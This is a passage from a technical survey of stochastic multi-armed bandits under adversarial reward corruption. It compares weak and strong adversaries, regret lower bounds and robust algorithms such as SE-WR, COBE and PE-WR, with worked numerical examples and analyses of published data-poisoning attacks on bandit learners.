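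Their alternative, policy regret, lets the adversary react to the comparison as well:

Policy regret = E[Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y),

where X_t is the learner's random choice in round t. Against an oblivious adversary the two measures agree.

No learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every reactive adversary. In the proof, y is an arm that the learner plays first with probability p > 0. The adversary sets the first loss to 0. From the second round on, it sets every loss to 1 if the learner's first play was y, and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is about pT, while always playing any other arm gives a loss of zero. The usual regret is zero, because in every round all arms have the same loss.

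The situation improves if the adversary remembers only the last m plays. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) uses the same scale, on which an oblivious adversary has memory 0 and a fully adaptive one has unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues take any learner whose ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J) and run it on blocks of τ rounds, with τ > m. It draws one arm per block, plays it throughout, and learns only the average loss at the end. Its policy regret is then at most

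τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term appears because the adversary's reaction to one block can affect only the first m rounds of the next. For EXP3, whose ordinary regret grows like √T, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret that grows like T^(2/3).

This remedy is the block play that helped with the weak adversary above. Suppose arm a is the best arm, and the adversary makes it look worthless in every round that follows a play of a. A learner that always plays a then observes a bad reward in nearly every round. Under policy regret, a is therefore a bad arm, and a learner that abandons it does well. But in a corrupted bandit, a is still the best arm, so abandoning it adds at least the smallest gap to the learner's regret in every round.

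The flaw in the usual benchmark does not arise when the learner's regret is Σ_t (μ* − μ(a_t)). The means are fixed before the game, and the adversary can change only the learner's beliefs about them, so always playing the best arm would earn μ* per round on average, however the adversary responded.

Lykouris and colleagues count altered rewards against a reactive adversary, so their benchmark has the flaw, but the budget limits the harm. If the adversary's total corruption never exceeds B in any run, policy regret in altered rewards is within 2B of regret in clean rewards, by the same reasoning as for ordinary regret. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, whose adversary needs a budget of about T.

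### The older hierarchy

Long before work on corrupted bandits began, computer scientists studying online algorithms had classified adversaries by what they can react to. An online algorithm must answer requests one at a time without knowing what comes next, as when a computer decides which data to keep in fast memory. Researchers judge the algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is roughly its cost divided by the adversary's cost for the same requests. The usual hierarchy of adversaries has three levels.

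| Adversary | When it chooses the requests | How its own cost is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | All of them before the start | Cheapest way to serve the whole sequence, in hindsight |
| Adaptive-online | Each one after seeing all earlier answers | Cost of its own answers, each given before it sees the algorithm's answer to that request |
| Adaptive-offline | Each one after seeing all earlier answers | Cheapest way to serve the whole sequence, in hindsight |

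Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms*, proved that randomization does not help against the adaptive-offline adversary. If a randomized algorithm achieves some ratio against it, a deterministic algorithm achieves that ratio too. The proof treats the requests and answers as a game in which both sides see every move. The moves alone decide who wins, because the hindsight cost depends only on the requests. In such a game of finite length, one side can force a win. If no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the ratio, then the adversary has a strategy that defeats every sequence of answers, including any that a randomized algorithm might draw.

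Wang and colleagues equate their medium adversary, the weak one here, with adaptive-online and their strong adversary with adaptive-offline, but the match is not exact. Both older adaptive adversaries choose each request with the same knowledge, before seeing the algorithm's answer to it. They differ in when they answer the requests themselves. The adaptive-online adversary must answer each request before it sees the algorithm's answer, much as the weak adversary must fix its corruption before the draw, while the adaptive-offline adversary answers in hindsight. In a corrupted bandit, the adversary answers no requests, and the benchmark is the best arm whether the adversary is weak or strong. The old theorem concerns competitive ratios and hindsight costs, so it cannot establish that randomization fails against a strong adversary in a bandit, which needs a separate argument.

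### Oblivious, prescient and malicious adversaries

A different set of three adversaries appears in best-arm identification, where the learner tries to name the best arm after as few pulls as possible and regret plays no part. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, let each pull return an arbitrary value with probability ε instead of a clean reward. Because these values can be arbitrarily large, they can move an arm's mean anywhere, so the learner looks for the arm with the highest median. The adversaries differ in what they know and in whether they can influence which pulls are contaminated:

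- The oblivious adversary chooses the distributions of the false values in advance.
- The prescient adversary chooses the false values knowing every clean reward, past and future, and which pulls will be contaminated. Chance alone still decides which pulls those are.
- The malicious adversary can also link contamination to the clean reward, for example by overwriting mostly low rewards, provided that the overall rate remains ε.

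Foresight gives the adversary no advantage against a median. The most damaging way to use false values is to put them all far out on the same side, and an oblivious adversary can do that without foresight. With ε = 0.1, either of the first two adversaries can move the apparent median to the point where 0.9F = 0.5, with F the share of clean rewards below that point. This is the 55.6th percentile of the clean distribution. A malicious adversary can choose to replace low rewards, so that F − 0.1 = 0.5, and reaches the 60th percentile. In general, the first two adversaries can shift the median by a fraction ε/(2(1 − ε)) of the clean distribution, and the malicious adversary can shift it by ε, which is just under twice as much when ε is small. More samples cannot remove either bias.

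The damage can be much larger than a factor of 2 when the learner has to compare arms. Altschuler and colleagues show that the number of samples grows like the sum of 1/(effective gap)², up to logarithmic factors, where the effective gap is the difference between two medians minus the bias of both arms. Their example is a salary survey to find the best-paid academic department. Suppose salaries in each of two departments are spread evenly over a $100,000 range, with medians $25,000 apart. With ε = 0.1, the bias per department is about $5,600 for the oblivious and prescient adversaries and $10,000 for the malicious one. The effective gaps are then about $13,900 and $5,000, so the malicious adversary makes the survey nearly eight times as long. If the medians were only $15,000 apart, the effective gap would still be about $3,900 against the first two adversaries, but no number of samples would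 be enough against the malicious one.

None of these adversaries reacts to the learner's choice of arm. The malicious adversary knows no more than the prescient one, and its only extra power is to make contamination depend on the clean reward. Gupta and colleagues call this contamination model weaker than their own. That is fair with respect to timing, since chance largely decides which pulls are contaminated, but the false values in this model are unbounded, while rewards in theirs stay between 0 and 1.

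Predictable learners are also much safer when chance picks the corrupted rounds. Altschuler and colleagues use a version of successive elimination against all three adversaries. Gupta and colleagues consider an adversary that can corrupt each round only with a fixed probability η, independently of everything else. This adversary knows which arm comes next but can't choose which rounds to corrupt. Against it, ordinary successive elimination has regret of order ηT + Σ 1/Δ(a), up to logarithmic factors, and the corruption term has no factor of K.

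Some results cover only adversaries that commit to their contamination in advance. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) assumes such an oblivious adversary. It goes back to using means instead of medians, for arms whose clean rewards rarely take extreme values. It also assumes that the effective gaps are positive, so that contamination cannot hide the best arm.

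*Taming the Monster Every Context* studies contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information about the situation before each choice. The adversary must choose which rounds to corrupt before play begins. If it corrupts n rounds, the regret is of order √(TD(n + log(|F|/δ))), up to logarithmic factors, where |F| is the number of candidate reward functions and D is the number of actions in the simplest case. Corruption multiplies the clean regret instead of adding to it. With a million rounds, ten actions and log(|F|/δ) = 10, the clean expression is 10,000, and 100 corrupted rounds raise it to about 33,000.

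## What does the adversary gain by seeing the chosen arm?

Every protection described so far requires the adversary to fix a round's corruption before the learner draws its arm. The strong adversary chooses the corruption after the draw, so it can use its budget only in rounds where the learner has picked the arm it wants to distort. If the learner knows the budget, this advantage multiplies the damage by about K, the number of arms.

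### Where the dilution argument breaks

In the proof of the dilution lemma, the random part of the corruption averages out to zero because the adversary fixes c_t(a) before the learner draws an arm. That step fails for a strong adversary, which can corrupt by c when the learner plays arm a and do nothing otherwise. If the learner plays arm a with probability q, the strong adversary uses qc of corruption per round on average, and all of it enters the learner's record. A weak adversary has to use c in every round to have the same effect.

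A strong adversary with budget C can therefore shift the estimate of an arm with n plays by C/n, so the arm that the learner plays least is the easiest to distort. A weak adversary with the same budget can shift the estimate by only about C/N in an epoch of N rounds, so the strong adversary's shift is larger by a factor of 1/q. In the earlier example of an arm played about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, 50 units of corruption shift the estimate by 0.5 if the adversary is strong and by 0.005 if it is weak.

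Importance weighting no longer helps. The learner still divides each observed reward by q, the probability of choosing that arm, which multiplies any corruption in the reward by 1/q. But the corruption now always affects the observed reward, instead of doing so only with probability q.

BARBAR plays an arm with an estimated gap near 1 about λ times per epoch, however long the epoch is. If λ is about 12,300, as in the earlier example, and an epoch lasts 300,000 rounds, a strong adversary can turn a reward of 1 into 0 on every play of that arm with about 12,300 units of corruption. A weak adversary would need 300,000.

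In the multi-layer race of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary can't see which layer is choosing, but a strong adversary doesn't need to. It lowers the best arm's reward whenever the learner plays that arm, in any layer. If the gaps are fixed, each layer that plays often enough discards the arm after playing it on the order of log T times. There are about log₂ T layers, so the attack needs total corruption on the order of log² T.

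### Hiding the best arm

Perhaps a cleverer way of randomizing would still help. Wang and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound: for any learner, a strong adversary with budget C can force regret of order KC if the game lasts more than KC rounds. They adapt the argument from an earlier theorem on linear bandits. It is short, and easiest to follow for an even number of arms:

1. Consider K possible games without noise. In game k, arm k always gives a reward of Δ and every other arm always gives 0.
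2. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the adversary changes the reward to 0. This costs Δ each time, so the budget lasts for M = C/Δ plays of that arm, rounded down.
3. Until the budget runs out, the learner sees only zeros, whichever game it is in.
4. Over the first M × K/2 rounds of zeros, at least half of the arms receive no more than M plays each, because otherwise the plays would add up to more than the number of rounds.
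5. Suppose the good arm is one of these. The adversary can then hide it throughout, and at least M(K/2 − 1) of the rounds go to arms that lose Δ each. The regret is at least MΔ(K/2 − 1), which is about C(K/2 − 1).

The gap cancels out. A smaller gap costs the learner less per round, but the adversary can hide it for proportionally longer.

Step 5 chooses the game after counting the plays. This is valid for a deterministic learner because its response to a run of zeros is known in advance. For a randomized learner, we can instead choose the arm that it would play least often on average while it sees only zeros. That average is at most M/2, so with probability at least one half the learner plays the arm no more than M times. The rest of the argument still holds, so randomness cannot remove the factor of K.

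The adversary in this proof only needs to know which arm is good and see the arm the learner has just played. It uses past play only to track its own budget, and because rewards are noiseless, it learns nothing from seeing the clean reward. The lower bound therefore applies to strong adversaries regardless of what they know about the clean reward.

With ten arms, a gap of 0.5 and a budget of 100, the strong adversary can hide the good arm's advantage for 200 plays. If the learner samples the arms evenly, those plays take 2,000 rounds, 1,800 of them on bad arms, for a regret of 900. The weak adversary has to lower the good arm's reward by 0.5 in every round, because the learner might draw that arm. Its budget runs out after 200 rounds, when the learner has played bad arms about 180 times, for a regret of 90. The weak adversary used about 90 of its 100 units in rounds when the learner played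 another arm.

A learner can do better than even sampling against the strong adversary. If it knows the budget and the gap, it can test one arm at a time, with 201 plays each, until it sees a reward. If the good arm is equally likely to be in any position, this learner tests 4.5 bad arms on average and loses about 450. Against the weak adversary, all arms look the same for 200 rounds, and the average loss is 90 whatever the learner does.

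The adversary gains from seeing the chosen arm because the learner must divide its plays among many arms. With two arms sampled evenly, seeing the chosen arm would only double the regret in this example, from 50 to 100.

### Widening the intervals

The defence that matches this lower bound is successive elimination with the widened confidence intervals of Lykouris and his co-authors. Wang and colleagues, who call it SE-WR, showed that it also works against strong adversaries, provided that the learner knows the budget C or an upper bound on it. Once every remaining arm has N plays, the radius is

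r = √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N,

where the first term covers noise and the second corruption. The learner discards every arm whose average is more than 2r below the highest. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within r of the true mean, so the best arm survives.

To find when a bad arm goes, suppose that N is large enough for each term of r to be at most Δ/8. Both averages are then within Δ/4 of their true means, so they differ by at least Δ/2, which is the most that 2r can be. The noise term requires 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² plays and the corruption term requires 8C/Δ. (Wang and colleagues state the lemma with 6C/Δ, but their proof uses 8C/Δ.) Each play of the arm loses Δ, so over the whole game the arm adds at most

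64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C

to the regret. The corruption part is a constant times C whatever the gap, because an error of C/N shrinks in proportion to the number of plays. The noise shrinks only like 1/√N, which is why its part still depends on Δ.

Lykouris and colleagues had analysed the same algorithm by requiring 64(log(2KT/δ) + C)/Δ² plays, as if both errors shrank at the slower rate. This gave a corruption term of C/Δ per arm, which for a gap of 0.01 is a hundred times C. The sharper count gives a total regret of order

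Σ_{a≠a*} log T/Δ(a) + KC,

where a* is the best arm. Wang and colleagues match it with a lower bound of the same form, obtained by adding the KC bound to the standard one for clean data. The two parts come from different games, one without noise and one without corruption. The sum therefore shows that a general guarantee needs both terms, but not that a single game forces the learner to pay both.

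SE-WR is deterministic, so the adversary can work out the entire schedule of plays in advance. This doesn't help it, because the radius already allows for all the corruption falling on one arm. Since the lower bound also covers randomized learners, randomizing could improve the corruption term by at most a constant factor, which the old theorem on online algorithms could not show.

Against a weak adversary, a learner that knows the budget can avoid the factor of K. Gupta and colleagues lengthen each epoch with extra plays of the apparent best arm, which dilutes the corruption in the estimates of all the other arms. If the apparent best arm is actually a bad one, the extra plays lose Δ in each of about C∞/Δ rounds, for a total of C∞, and the learner incurs this loss only once for all the arms together. Against a strong adversary the extra plays don't help, because the error in an arm's estimate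 depends on that arm's own plays. The learner must then play each arm about C/Δ times and lose C on each.

When the learner knows the budget, corruption adds unavoidable regret of order C∞ against a weak adversary and KC against a strong one. The budgets are comparable because a strong adversary has no reason to alter the rewards of arms the learner didn't play, so C and C∞ are equal. If the learner doesn't know the budget, the difference between the two adversaries is even larger.

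### What the caution costs

SE-WR incurs most of the extra regret from guarding against corruption even if no attack comes. Consider the ten arms again, with nine bad arms at a gap of 0.5 and a budget of 100, and let T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01. The figures below ignore sampling noise in the averages but include the margin for it. Without the C/N term, the learner would discard the bad arms after about 306 plays each, for a regret of about 1,400. With the term and no attack, it discards them after about 935 plays each, for a regret of about 4,200. An adversary that uses its whole budget to lower the best arm's rewards raises this to about 1,210 plays each, for a regret of about 5,400. The C/N term therefore adds about 2,800 to the regret, more than twice the 1,200 or so that the attack adds.

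The bound with log T/Δ(a) is of little use when some gaps are tiny. Wang and co-authors therefore also give two versions of the algorithm, SE-WR-Stop, that stop discarding after a set number of plays per arm and divide the remaining rounds evenly among the surviving candidates. To see how this works, fix a tolerance ε. Arms within ε of the best cost at most εT over the whole game, however often the learner plays them. Each of the others costs at most about log(KT/δ)/ε + C. Setting ε = √(K log(KT/δ)/T) balances the terms that don't involve C, and with δ = K/T the regret is of order

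√(KT log T) + KC.

This matches the gap-free lower bound of √(KT) + KC except for the logarithm. The same calculation applies to SE-WR without the stopping rule, so the result doesn't depend on that rule. In one set of simulations without corruption, the two versions with the stopping rule did worst because they stopped while some bad arms were still candidates.

The second version has regret of order √(KT(log T + C)), which grows only with the square root of the budget but is worse than the first version's regret whenever KC is below T. With ten arms, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, the first expression is about 22,000 and the second about 101,000. Wang and colleagues need the second version as a component of a learner that doesn't know the budget.

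Their main simulations with a known budget used ten arms that pay 1 or 0, with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds. The adversary used a strategy designed to mislead UCB-type learners, with budgets of up to 9,000. SE-WR and its stopping versions kept sublinear regret, while the Lykouris et al. learner that switches at random between a fast and a slow copy did poorly. With a budget of 9,000, KC (the number of arms times the budget) is 90,000, which is what a learner would lose by playing the worst arm in every round. The theory guarantees nothing at that budget, so the good results there suggest that the attack was far from the worst possible.

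### Infinitely many arms

A shop that can set any price between 0 and 1 has infinitely many arms, so a bound of order KC is useless. The shop can still learn if similar prices have similar results. In a Lipschitz bandit, each arm is a point in a space with a known distance, and the mean rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) studies this problem under both adversaries.

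Their learner for a strong adversary with a known budget modifies the existing zooming algorithm, which keeps a finite list of active arms. Each active arm stands for all the arms within its confidence radius. If some arm is outside the radius of every active arm, the learner adds it to the list and plays it. Otherwise it plays the active arm with the highest sum of average reward and twice the radius. The radius of a frequently played arm shrinks and exposes new arms beside it, so the learner searches promising regions more and more finely.

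Kang and colleagues make the method robust by using the radius

r(x) = √((4 ln T + 2 ln(2/δ))/n(x)) + C/n(x),

where n(x) is the number of plays of arm x. They also add a step that discards regions with clearly low rewards. The extra term C/n(x) is the same as in SE-WR, but here it also affects which arms the learner tries. No two arms are more than distance 1 apart, so the ball around the first arm covers the whole space until that arm has more than C plays. With a budget of 1,000, the learner spends its first 1,000 rounds on one arbitrary price. Kang and colleagues recognize that the radius is too cautious for large budgets and suggest capping the extra term at 1, but a radius of 1 still covers everything.

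The regret depends on a number d_z, the zooming dimension, which measures how many arms are nearly as good as the best. The number of small balls needed to cover all arms within r of the best grows like r^(−d_z) as r shrinks. If the arms are points in k-dimensional space and the reward has a smooth, rounded peak, d_z is k/2. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

T^((d_z+1)/(d_z+2)) + C^(1/(d_z+1)) T^(d_z/(d_z+1)).

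The first term is the regret without corruption. The second is the KC rule with the number of arms replaced by the number of regions the learner must tell apart. If the learner ignores differences smaller than ρ, it adds up to ρT to its regret and has about ρ^(−d_z) regions to compare, each of which adds C. The total ρT + Cρ^(−d_z) is smallest, up to a constant, at ρ = (C/T)^(1/(d_z+1)), which gives the second term.

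Kang and co-authors also prove that, against a strong adversary, even a learner that knows the budget cannot avoid the second term. As before, the adversary hides the best arm. The proof divides the space into small cells and gives one a low peak in reward, which the adversary flattens whenever the learner plays in that cell.

A different learner, RMEL, handles the weak adversary without needing to know the budget. It is the multi-layer race with regions in place of arms. Each layer covers the space with balls, plays every ball equally often, discards those with low average rewards and then covers what is left with balls half the size. As with the original race, the proof holds only for an adversary that moves first.

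The table gives the orders of the bounds without logarithmic factors. The last column sets all constants to 1, with d_z = 1, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000.

| Adversary | Learner | Knows the budget | Regret at most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Widened zooming | Yes | T^((d_z+1)/(d_z+2)) + C^(1/(d_z+1)) T^(d_z/(d_z+1)) | 42,000 |
| Weak | RMEL | No | (C∞^(1/(d_z+2)) + 1) T^((d_z+1)/(d_z+2)) | 110,000 |

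The bound against the weaker adversary is larger in this example, and RMEL's corruption term is always at least as large as widened zooming's when the budget is at most T. This is because widened zooming is given the budget and RMEL is not. Widened zooming has the same guarantee against a weak adversary, so the comparison measures the effect of not knowing the budget and not what the adversary gains by moving second.

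Kang and colleagues simulated attacks that reacted to the arm the learner had just played, using 50,000 or 60,000 rounds and budgets of 3,000 and 4,500. RMEL had the lowest regret of the methods they compared, while the ordinary zooming algorithm had linear regret. One attack lowered the reward of arms near the best one, with probability one half whenever the learner played them. The other replaced the rewards of arms outside a target region with noise. Neither was designed to exploit RMEL's layers, so the results don't contradict the theory.

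The size of a strong adversary's advantage is less clear in a Lipschitz bandit than with K arms. In the example with d_z = 1, a strong adversary can force regret of order 32,000. For the weak adversary, Kang and colleagues prove only that regret of order C∞, here 1,000, is unavoidable, and regret is already about 10,000 without corruption. They leave open whether any learner can limit regret to the sum of those two terms, as learners with finitely many arms can.

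## Can the learner cope without knowing how much corruption to expect?

SE-WR and widened zooming take the corruption budget C as an input, but a platform seldom knows how many fake clicks a rival will buy. If it guesses too low, the adversary can make SE-WR permanently discard the best arm. Guessing too high adds regret, because the algorithm guards against more corruption than occurs.

Against a weak adversary, the learner loses little by not knowing the corruption budget. BARBAR and Tsallis-INF don't use it, and *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a general method for converting learners that need the budget into ones that don't. No such method can exist against a strong adversary, because a small amount of corruption can mislead any learner that has low regret on clean data.

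### Running several guesses at once

Wei and colleagues start from any base learner that takes a guess θ at the corruption and has regret of order √T + θ as long as the corruption stays below θ. Their adversary chooses each round's corruption from the history of earlier rounds, and they count the budget as C∞. Their method, COBE, works as follows:

1. Set up copies of the base learner with guesses 2^k, 2^(k+1) and so on, up to about T. The smallest guess is about √T.
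2. In each round, draw one copy at random. The copy with guess 2^i has probability 2^(k−i−1), and the copy with the smallest guess gets what is left, just over one half.
3. Let that copy choose the action, and enter the reward in its record only.
4. Divide each copy's total reward by its probability, which estimates what the copy would have earned by playing every round. If a copy trails one with a larger guess by more than its own guarantee and sampling error can explain, discard the smallest guess and restart with the others.

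The probability of choosing a copy halves each time its guess doubles. If the true budget is at most 2^i, the copy with that guess is exposed to about 2^(k−1) units of corruption or fewer, so every copy can use the same modest allowance for corruption.

With a million rounds, the guesses double from 1,024 to 1,048,576, so there are 11 copies. A copy whose guess is right meets at most 512 units of corruption on average. Wei and colleagues add a safety margin, so for δ = 0.01 each copy is built to handle about 1,030. Suppose C∞ is 5,000. COBE draws the copy with guess 8,192 once in 16 rounds, so that copy meets about 310 units and is safe. The copy with guess 1,024 plays half the rounds and meets about 2,500 units, which may be enough to make it settle on a bad action. If its scaled reward then falls well behind, COBE discards it and restarts with 2,048 as the smallest guess. If its reward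 keeps up, the corruption has done little harm. With high probability COBE never discards the guess 8,192, so it restarts at most three times.

Comparing the copies also adds to the regret. A copy that plays a fraction α of the rounds has a sampling error of about √(T/α) in its scaled reward. For the copy whose guess is right, α is roughly √T/C∞, so the error is about √(√T × C∞), which never exceeds the larger of √T and C∞. In the example, this error is 4,000. The total regret is therefore of order √T + C∞, up to logarithmic factors from the number of copies and restarts.

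The multi-layer race of Lykouris and colleagues uses the same sampling idea, but it works only for successive elimination because it passes lists of discarded arms between copies. COBE compares only rewards, so a better base learner directly improves the result. For linear bandits with d features and changing action sets, Wei and colleagues' additive bound is d^4.5 √T + d^4 C∞. He and colleagues point out that using their learner as COBE's base would reduce this to d√T + dC∞.

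COBE's guarantee includes a √T term even when the gaps are large and the data are clean. For problems with a single best policy (a rule for choosing actions) and no changing contexts, Wei and colleagues add another stage. The copies first identify a candidate for the best policy. The learner then plays the candidate most of the time and checks it against a budget-agnostic learner restricted to the other policies. This lowers the regret to order min(√T, 1/Δ) + C∞, again up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem.

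Not knowing the corruption budget can still add a logarithm to the learner's regret. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets prices for buyers with unknown valuations. In this setting, no algorithm, even a randomized one, can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T without knowing the budget. BARBAR's guarantee contains a log² T term at the same confidence, but the pricing result does not show whether that term is necessary for bandits.

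### Where COBE needs the adversary to move first

The argument is the same as for the dilution lemma, except that COBE draws a copy instead of an arm. The adversary fixes each round's corruption before the draw. If that corruption is at most 1 in any single round, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a copy that plays a fraction α of the rounds encounters total corruption of at most 1.25 αC∞ + 21 ln(T/δ). The comparison in step 4 also relies on this order of moves, because dividing a copy's reward by α gives a correct estimate on average only if the rewards on offer do not depend on which copy COBE draws.

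A strong adversary can single out a copy by the action it plays. Suppose in the example only the copy with guess 8,192 still plays the best action regularly. The adversary lowers the reward whenever the learner plays that action, so nearly all of the 5,000 units of corruption fall on that copy, which was built to handle 1,030. The copy is good, but its record is now poor, so COBE has no basis for preferring it.

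Different probabilities or a cleverer comparison would not help. Wang and colleagues state that, in general, if a learner has regret R on clean data, a strong adversary with a budget of order R can force regret proportional to T. They do not prove this but credit earlier work by Zuo and by He and colleagues.

### Two games that look the same

The argument needs only two arms and rewards without noise:

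- In the first game, arm 1 always pays 0.5 and arm 2 always pays 0.25. There is no adversary. Each play of arm 2 loses 0.25, so a learner with average regret R plays it at most 4R times on average.
- In the second game, arm 1 still pays 0.5, but arm 2 pays 0.75. Whenever the learner plays arm 2, the adversary subtracts 0.5, and the learner sees 0.25.

The learner sees the same rewards in both games, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second game, it plays arm 2, now the best arm, at most 4R times on average and loses 0.25 in each remaining round. The adversary corrupts the reward by 0.5 each time the learner plays arm 2, for a total of at most 2R on average.

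With a million rounds and R = √T = 1,000, the learner plays the best arm, arm 2, at most 4,000 times on average, so the adversary uses at most about 2,000 units of corruption and the learner loses about 249,000. An adversary with a fixed budget needs a little more, in case the learner plays arm 2 unusually often. The learner plays it more than 8,000 times in at most half of all runs, so a budget of 4,000 units lasts the whole game at least half the time. A weak adversary would have to lower arm 2's reward in every round in case the learner chose it, which would use 500,000 units.

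The argument holds however the learner chooses arms, so randomizing doesn't help. Noise doesn't help either. If both arms have noise of the same shape, the adversary still subtracts 0.5 each time. If the rewards are clicks, it turns two thirds of arm 2's clicks into non-clicks, which is the same amount of corruption on average.

The attack needs a smaller budget when there are more arms. Suppose the first game has ten arms, nine of which have a mean reward of 0.25. The learner spreads its 4,000 plays of bad arms over these nine, so it plays at least one of them at most about 444 times on average. The adversary makes that arm the best one in the second game and hides it with about 222 units of corruption. In general, a budget of order R/K is enough. For linear bandits, He and colleagues prove the corresponding result, with a budget of order R/d, by extending an argument that Bogunovic and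 colleagues (2021) had made for two dimensions.

The learners that do best on clean data are the easiest to deceive. One with regret of log T/Δ, or about 55 in the first game, plays arm 2 only about 220 times, so the adversary needs about 110 units of corruption to deceive it. SE-WR avoids this when it is given the budget, because it plays every arm on the order of C/Δ times even if nobody attacks. These extra plays raise its clean regret to order KC, but they also prevent an adversary with budget C from hiding the best arm.

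### Which bounds are still possible

Suppose a learner that does not know the corruption budget C has regret of order T^α + C^β for every C, with α below 1. On clean data its regret is of order T^α, so an adversary with a budget of order T^α can force regret of order T. At that budget the bound is T^α + T^(αβ), which reaches order T only if αβ is at least 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that β must be at least 1/α. A learner with clean regret √T needs a corruption term of at least C², and one with clean regret T^(2/3) needs at least C^1.5.

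If the clean regret is only logarithmic, adding a power of C to it cannot give a valid bound on regret under corruption. A bound of the form (log T)^a + C^β would imply that regret is at most a power of log T when the budget is of order (log T)^a, but a budget of that order is enough to force linear regret. Bounds that multiply powers of T and C are also limited. If the regret is of order T^α C^β, then β must be at least 1/α − 1.

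Against a weak adversary, which moves first, COBE achieves regret of order √T + C∞, which is linear in the corruption C∞. Over a million rounds, a corruption budget of 1,000 therefore leaves the order of the regret bound unchanged, ignoring logarithms. The same budget can ruin a learner with √T regret if the adversary moves second.

### What published attacks cost

Researchers designed attacks that need little corruption before they had defences. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), an attacker called Alice wants a learner called Bob to play a target arm in almost every round. If she knows the arms' mean rewards, then whenever Bob plays another arm, she lowers its reward so that its mean falls just below the target's. Bob's algorithm has logarithmic regret on clean data, so he tries each of the other arms only about log T times in T rounds. Alice's expected total corruption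 is therefore of order log T times the sum of the reductions needed on each of those arms.

Alice can also subtract a fixed amount A every time, which takes total corruption of order A log T, but she has to know how large A must be. The main attack in the paper avoids this by estimating the means during the game. Its total corruption is that of the fully informed attack plus a term for the noise. Wang and colleagues place Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) in the same line of work, on attacks that drive learners with logarithmic regret to linear regret.

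Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* reduces the total corruption needed to attack UCB to order √log T and shows that no attack can do better, apart from a log log T factor. The lower bound comes from the margin the learner adds for uncertainty. Zuo's version of UCB adds 3σ√(log t/N) to the average reward of an arm played N times, where σ measures the noise. To stop the learner from returning to a good arm, the attacker must cancel both the gap Δ and this margin, which takes the least corruption when N is small. After a single play in a million-round game, the margin is about 11σ, so reducing that play's reward by about Δ + 11σ keeps the learner away.

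This kind of attack works only if rewards can be very low. If observed rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower the reward by at most 1 per play. UCB then keeps returning to the arm until it has played it on the order of log T times, so the attacker again needs total corruption of order log T. This agrees with the earlier result that UCB's regret stays sublinear if the contamination grows more slowly than log T.

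The same weakness appears outside the basic multi-armed bandit. Zhao and colleagues report a 2020 result in which an attacker can make a linear contextual bandit algorithm choose any action the attacker wants in almost every round, with total corruption that grows only logarithmically.

Attacking a learner takes more corruption if the learner explores more. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) considers an attacker that knows the learner's regret is of order T^α but not which algorithm it uses. The paper proves that such an attacker needs total corruption of at least order T^α against some learners, such as EXP3, which plays every arm a minimum number of times. In the easier of the paper's two scenarios, its attack needs no more than that, which is about 1,000 units for √T regret and a million rounds. In the general scenario, the attack needs order T^((1+α)/2), or about 32,000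 units, and whether less would be enough is an open question.

### Learning within the limit

PE-WR, by Wang and colleagues, achieves the exponent 2 that √T regret requires. It is successive elimination in phases:

1. Phase h lasts K × 2^h rounds, which the learner divides equally among the remaining arms.
2. At the end of the phase, the learner discards arms using only that phase's data and a widened confidence interval. The budget it assumes for the interval is the smaller of √T/K and 2^(H−h−1), where H is about log₂ T.

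The phases double in length, and in the later ones the assumed budget halves from one phase to the next. The best arm survives as long as the assumed budget stays above the true budget C. Let L be the length of the first phase in which the assumed budget falls below C. From then on, the adversary may get the best arm discarded, but only in favour of an arm whose mean is within about 2KC/L of the best. Only about log₂ C phases remain, so at most on the order of C × L rounds are left. The extra loss is of order KC², and the total regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms.

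With ten arms, a million rounds and a true budget of 20, the assumed budget first falls below 20 in phase 14, which lasts 163,840 rounds. If the learner discards the best arm in that phase, it keeps one that is worse by at most 0.0024, which adds up to about 1,600 to its regret over the remaining 672,000 rounds. The proof covers only budgets up to √T/K, here 100. The bound becomes trivial only at about √(T/K), here 316, although Wang and colleagues dismiss all budgets above √T/K on the grounds that the bound is trivial there.

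Their other algorithm, MS-SE-WR, runs about log₂ T copies of SE-WR-Stop with different assumed budgets and uses a model selection algorithm to learn which copy to use. This gives two bounds, √(KC) T^(2/3) and KC√T, which match the limit for multiplicative bounds in T and C. These results are less secure than the one for PE-WR. The general lemma on model selection, as Wang and colleagues print it, implies a bound of order (KC)^(1/3) √T for one version, which would contradict their own lower bound. They also don't examine whether a strong adversary can mislead the random selection among copies.

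A simpler method is to assume a budget and hope that it is high enough. If SE-WR-Stop assumes √(T/K), its regret is of order √(KT log T) for every true budget up to √(T/K), because the protection adds K√(T/K) = √(KT). Above that budget, neither algorithm has a useful guarantee, since PE-WR's bound is larger than T. Up to constants and logarithms, the fixed assumption is therefore at least as good as PE-WR's bound at every budget. Similarly, a learner that assumes T^(2/3)/K does at least as well as the bound √(KC) T^(2/3).

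The table compares the orders for ten arms and a million rounds, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

| True budget C | PE-WR | MS-SE-WR, √(KC) T^(2/3) | SE-WR-Stop assuming 316 | SE-WR-Stop assuming 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,200 | 100,000 | 6,300 | 13,200 |
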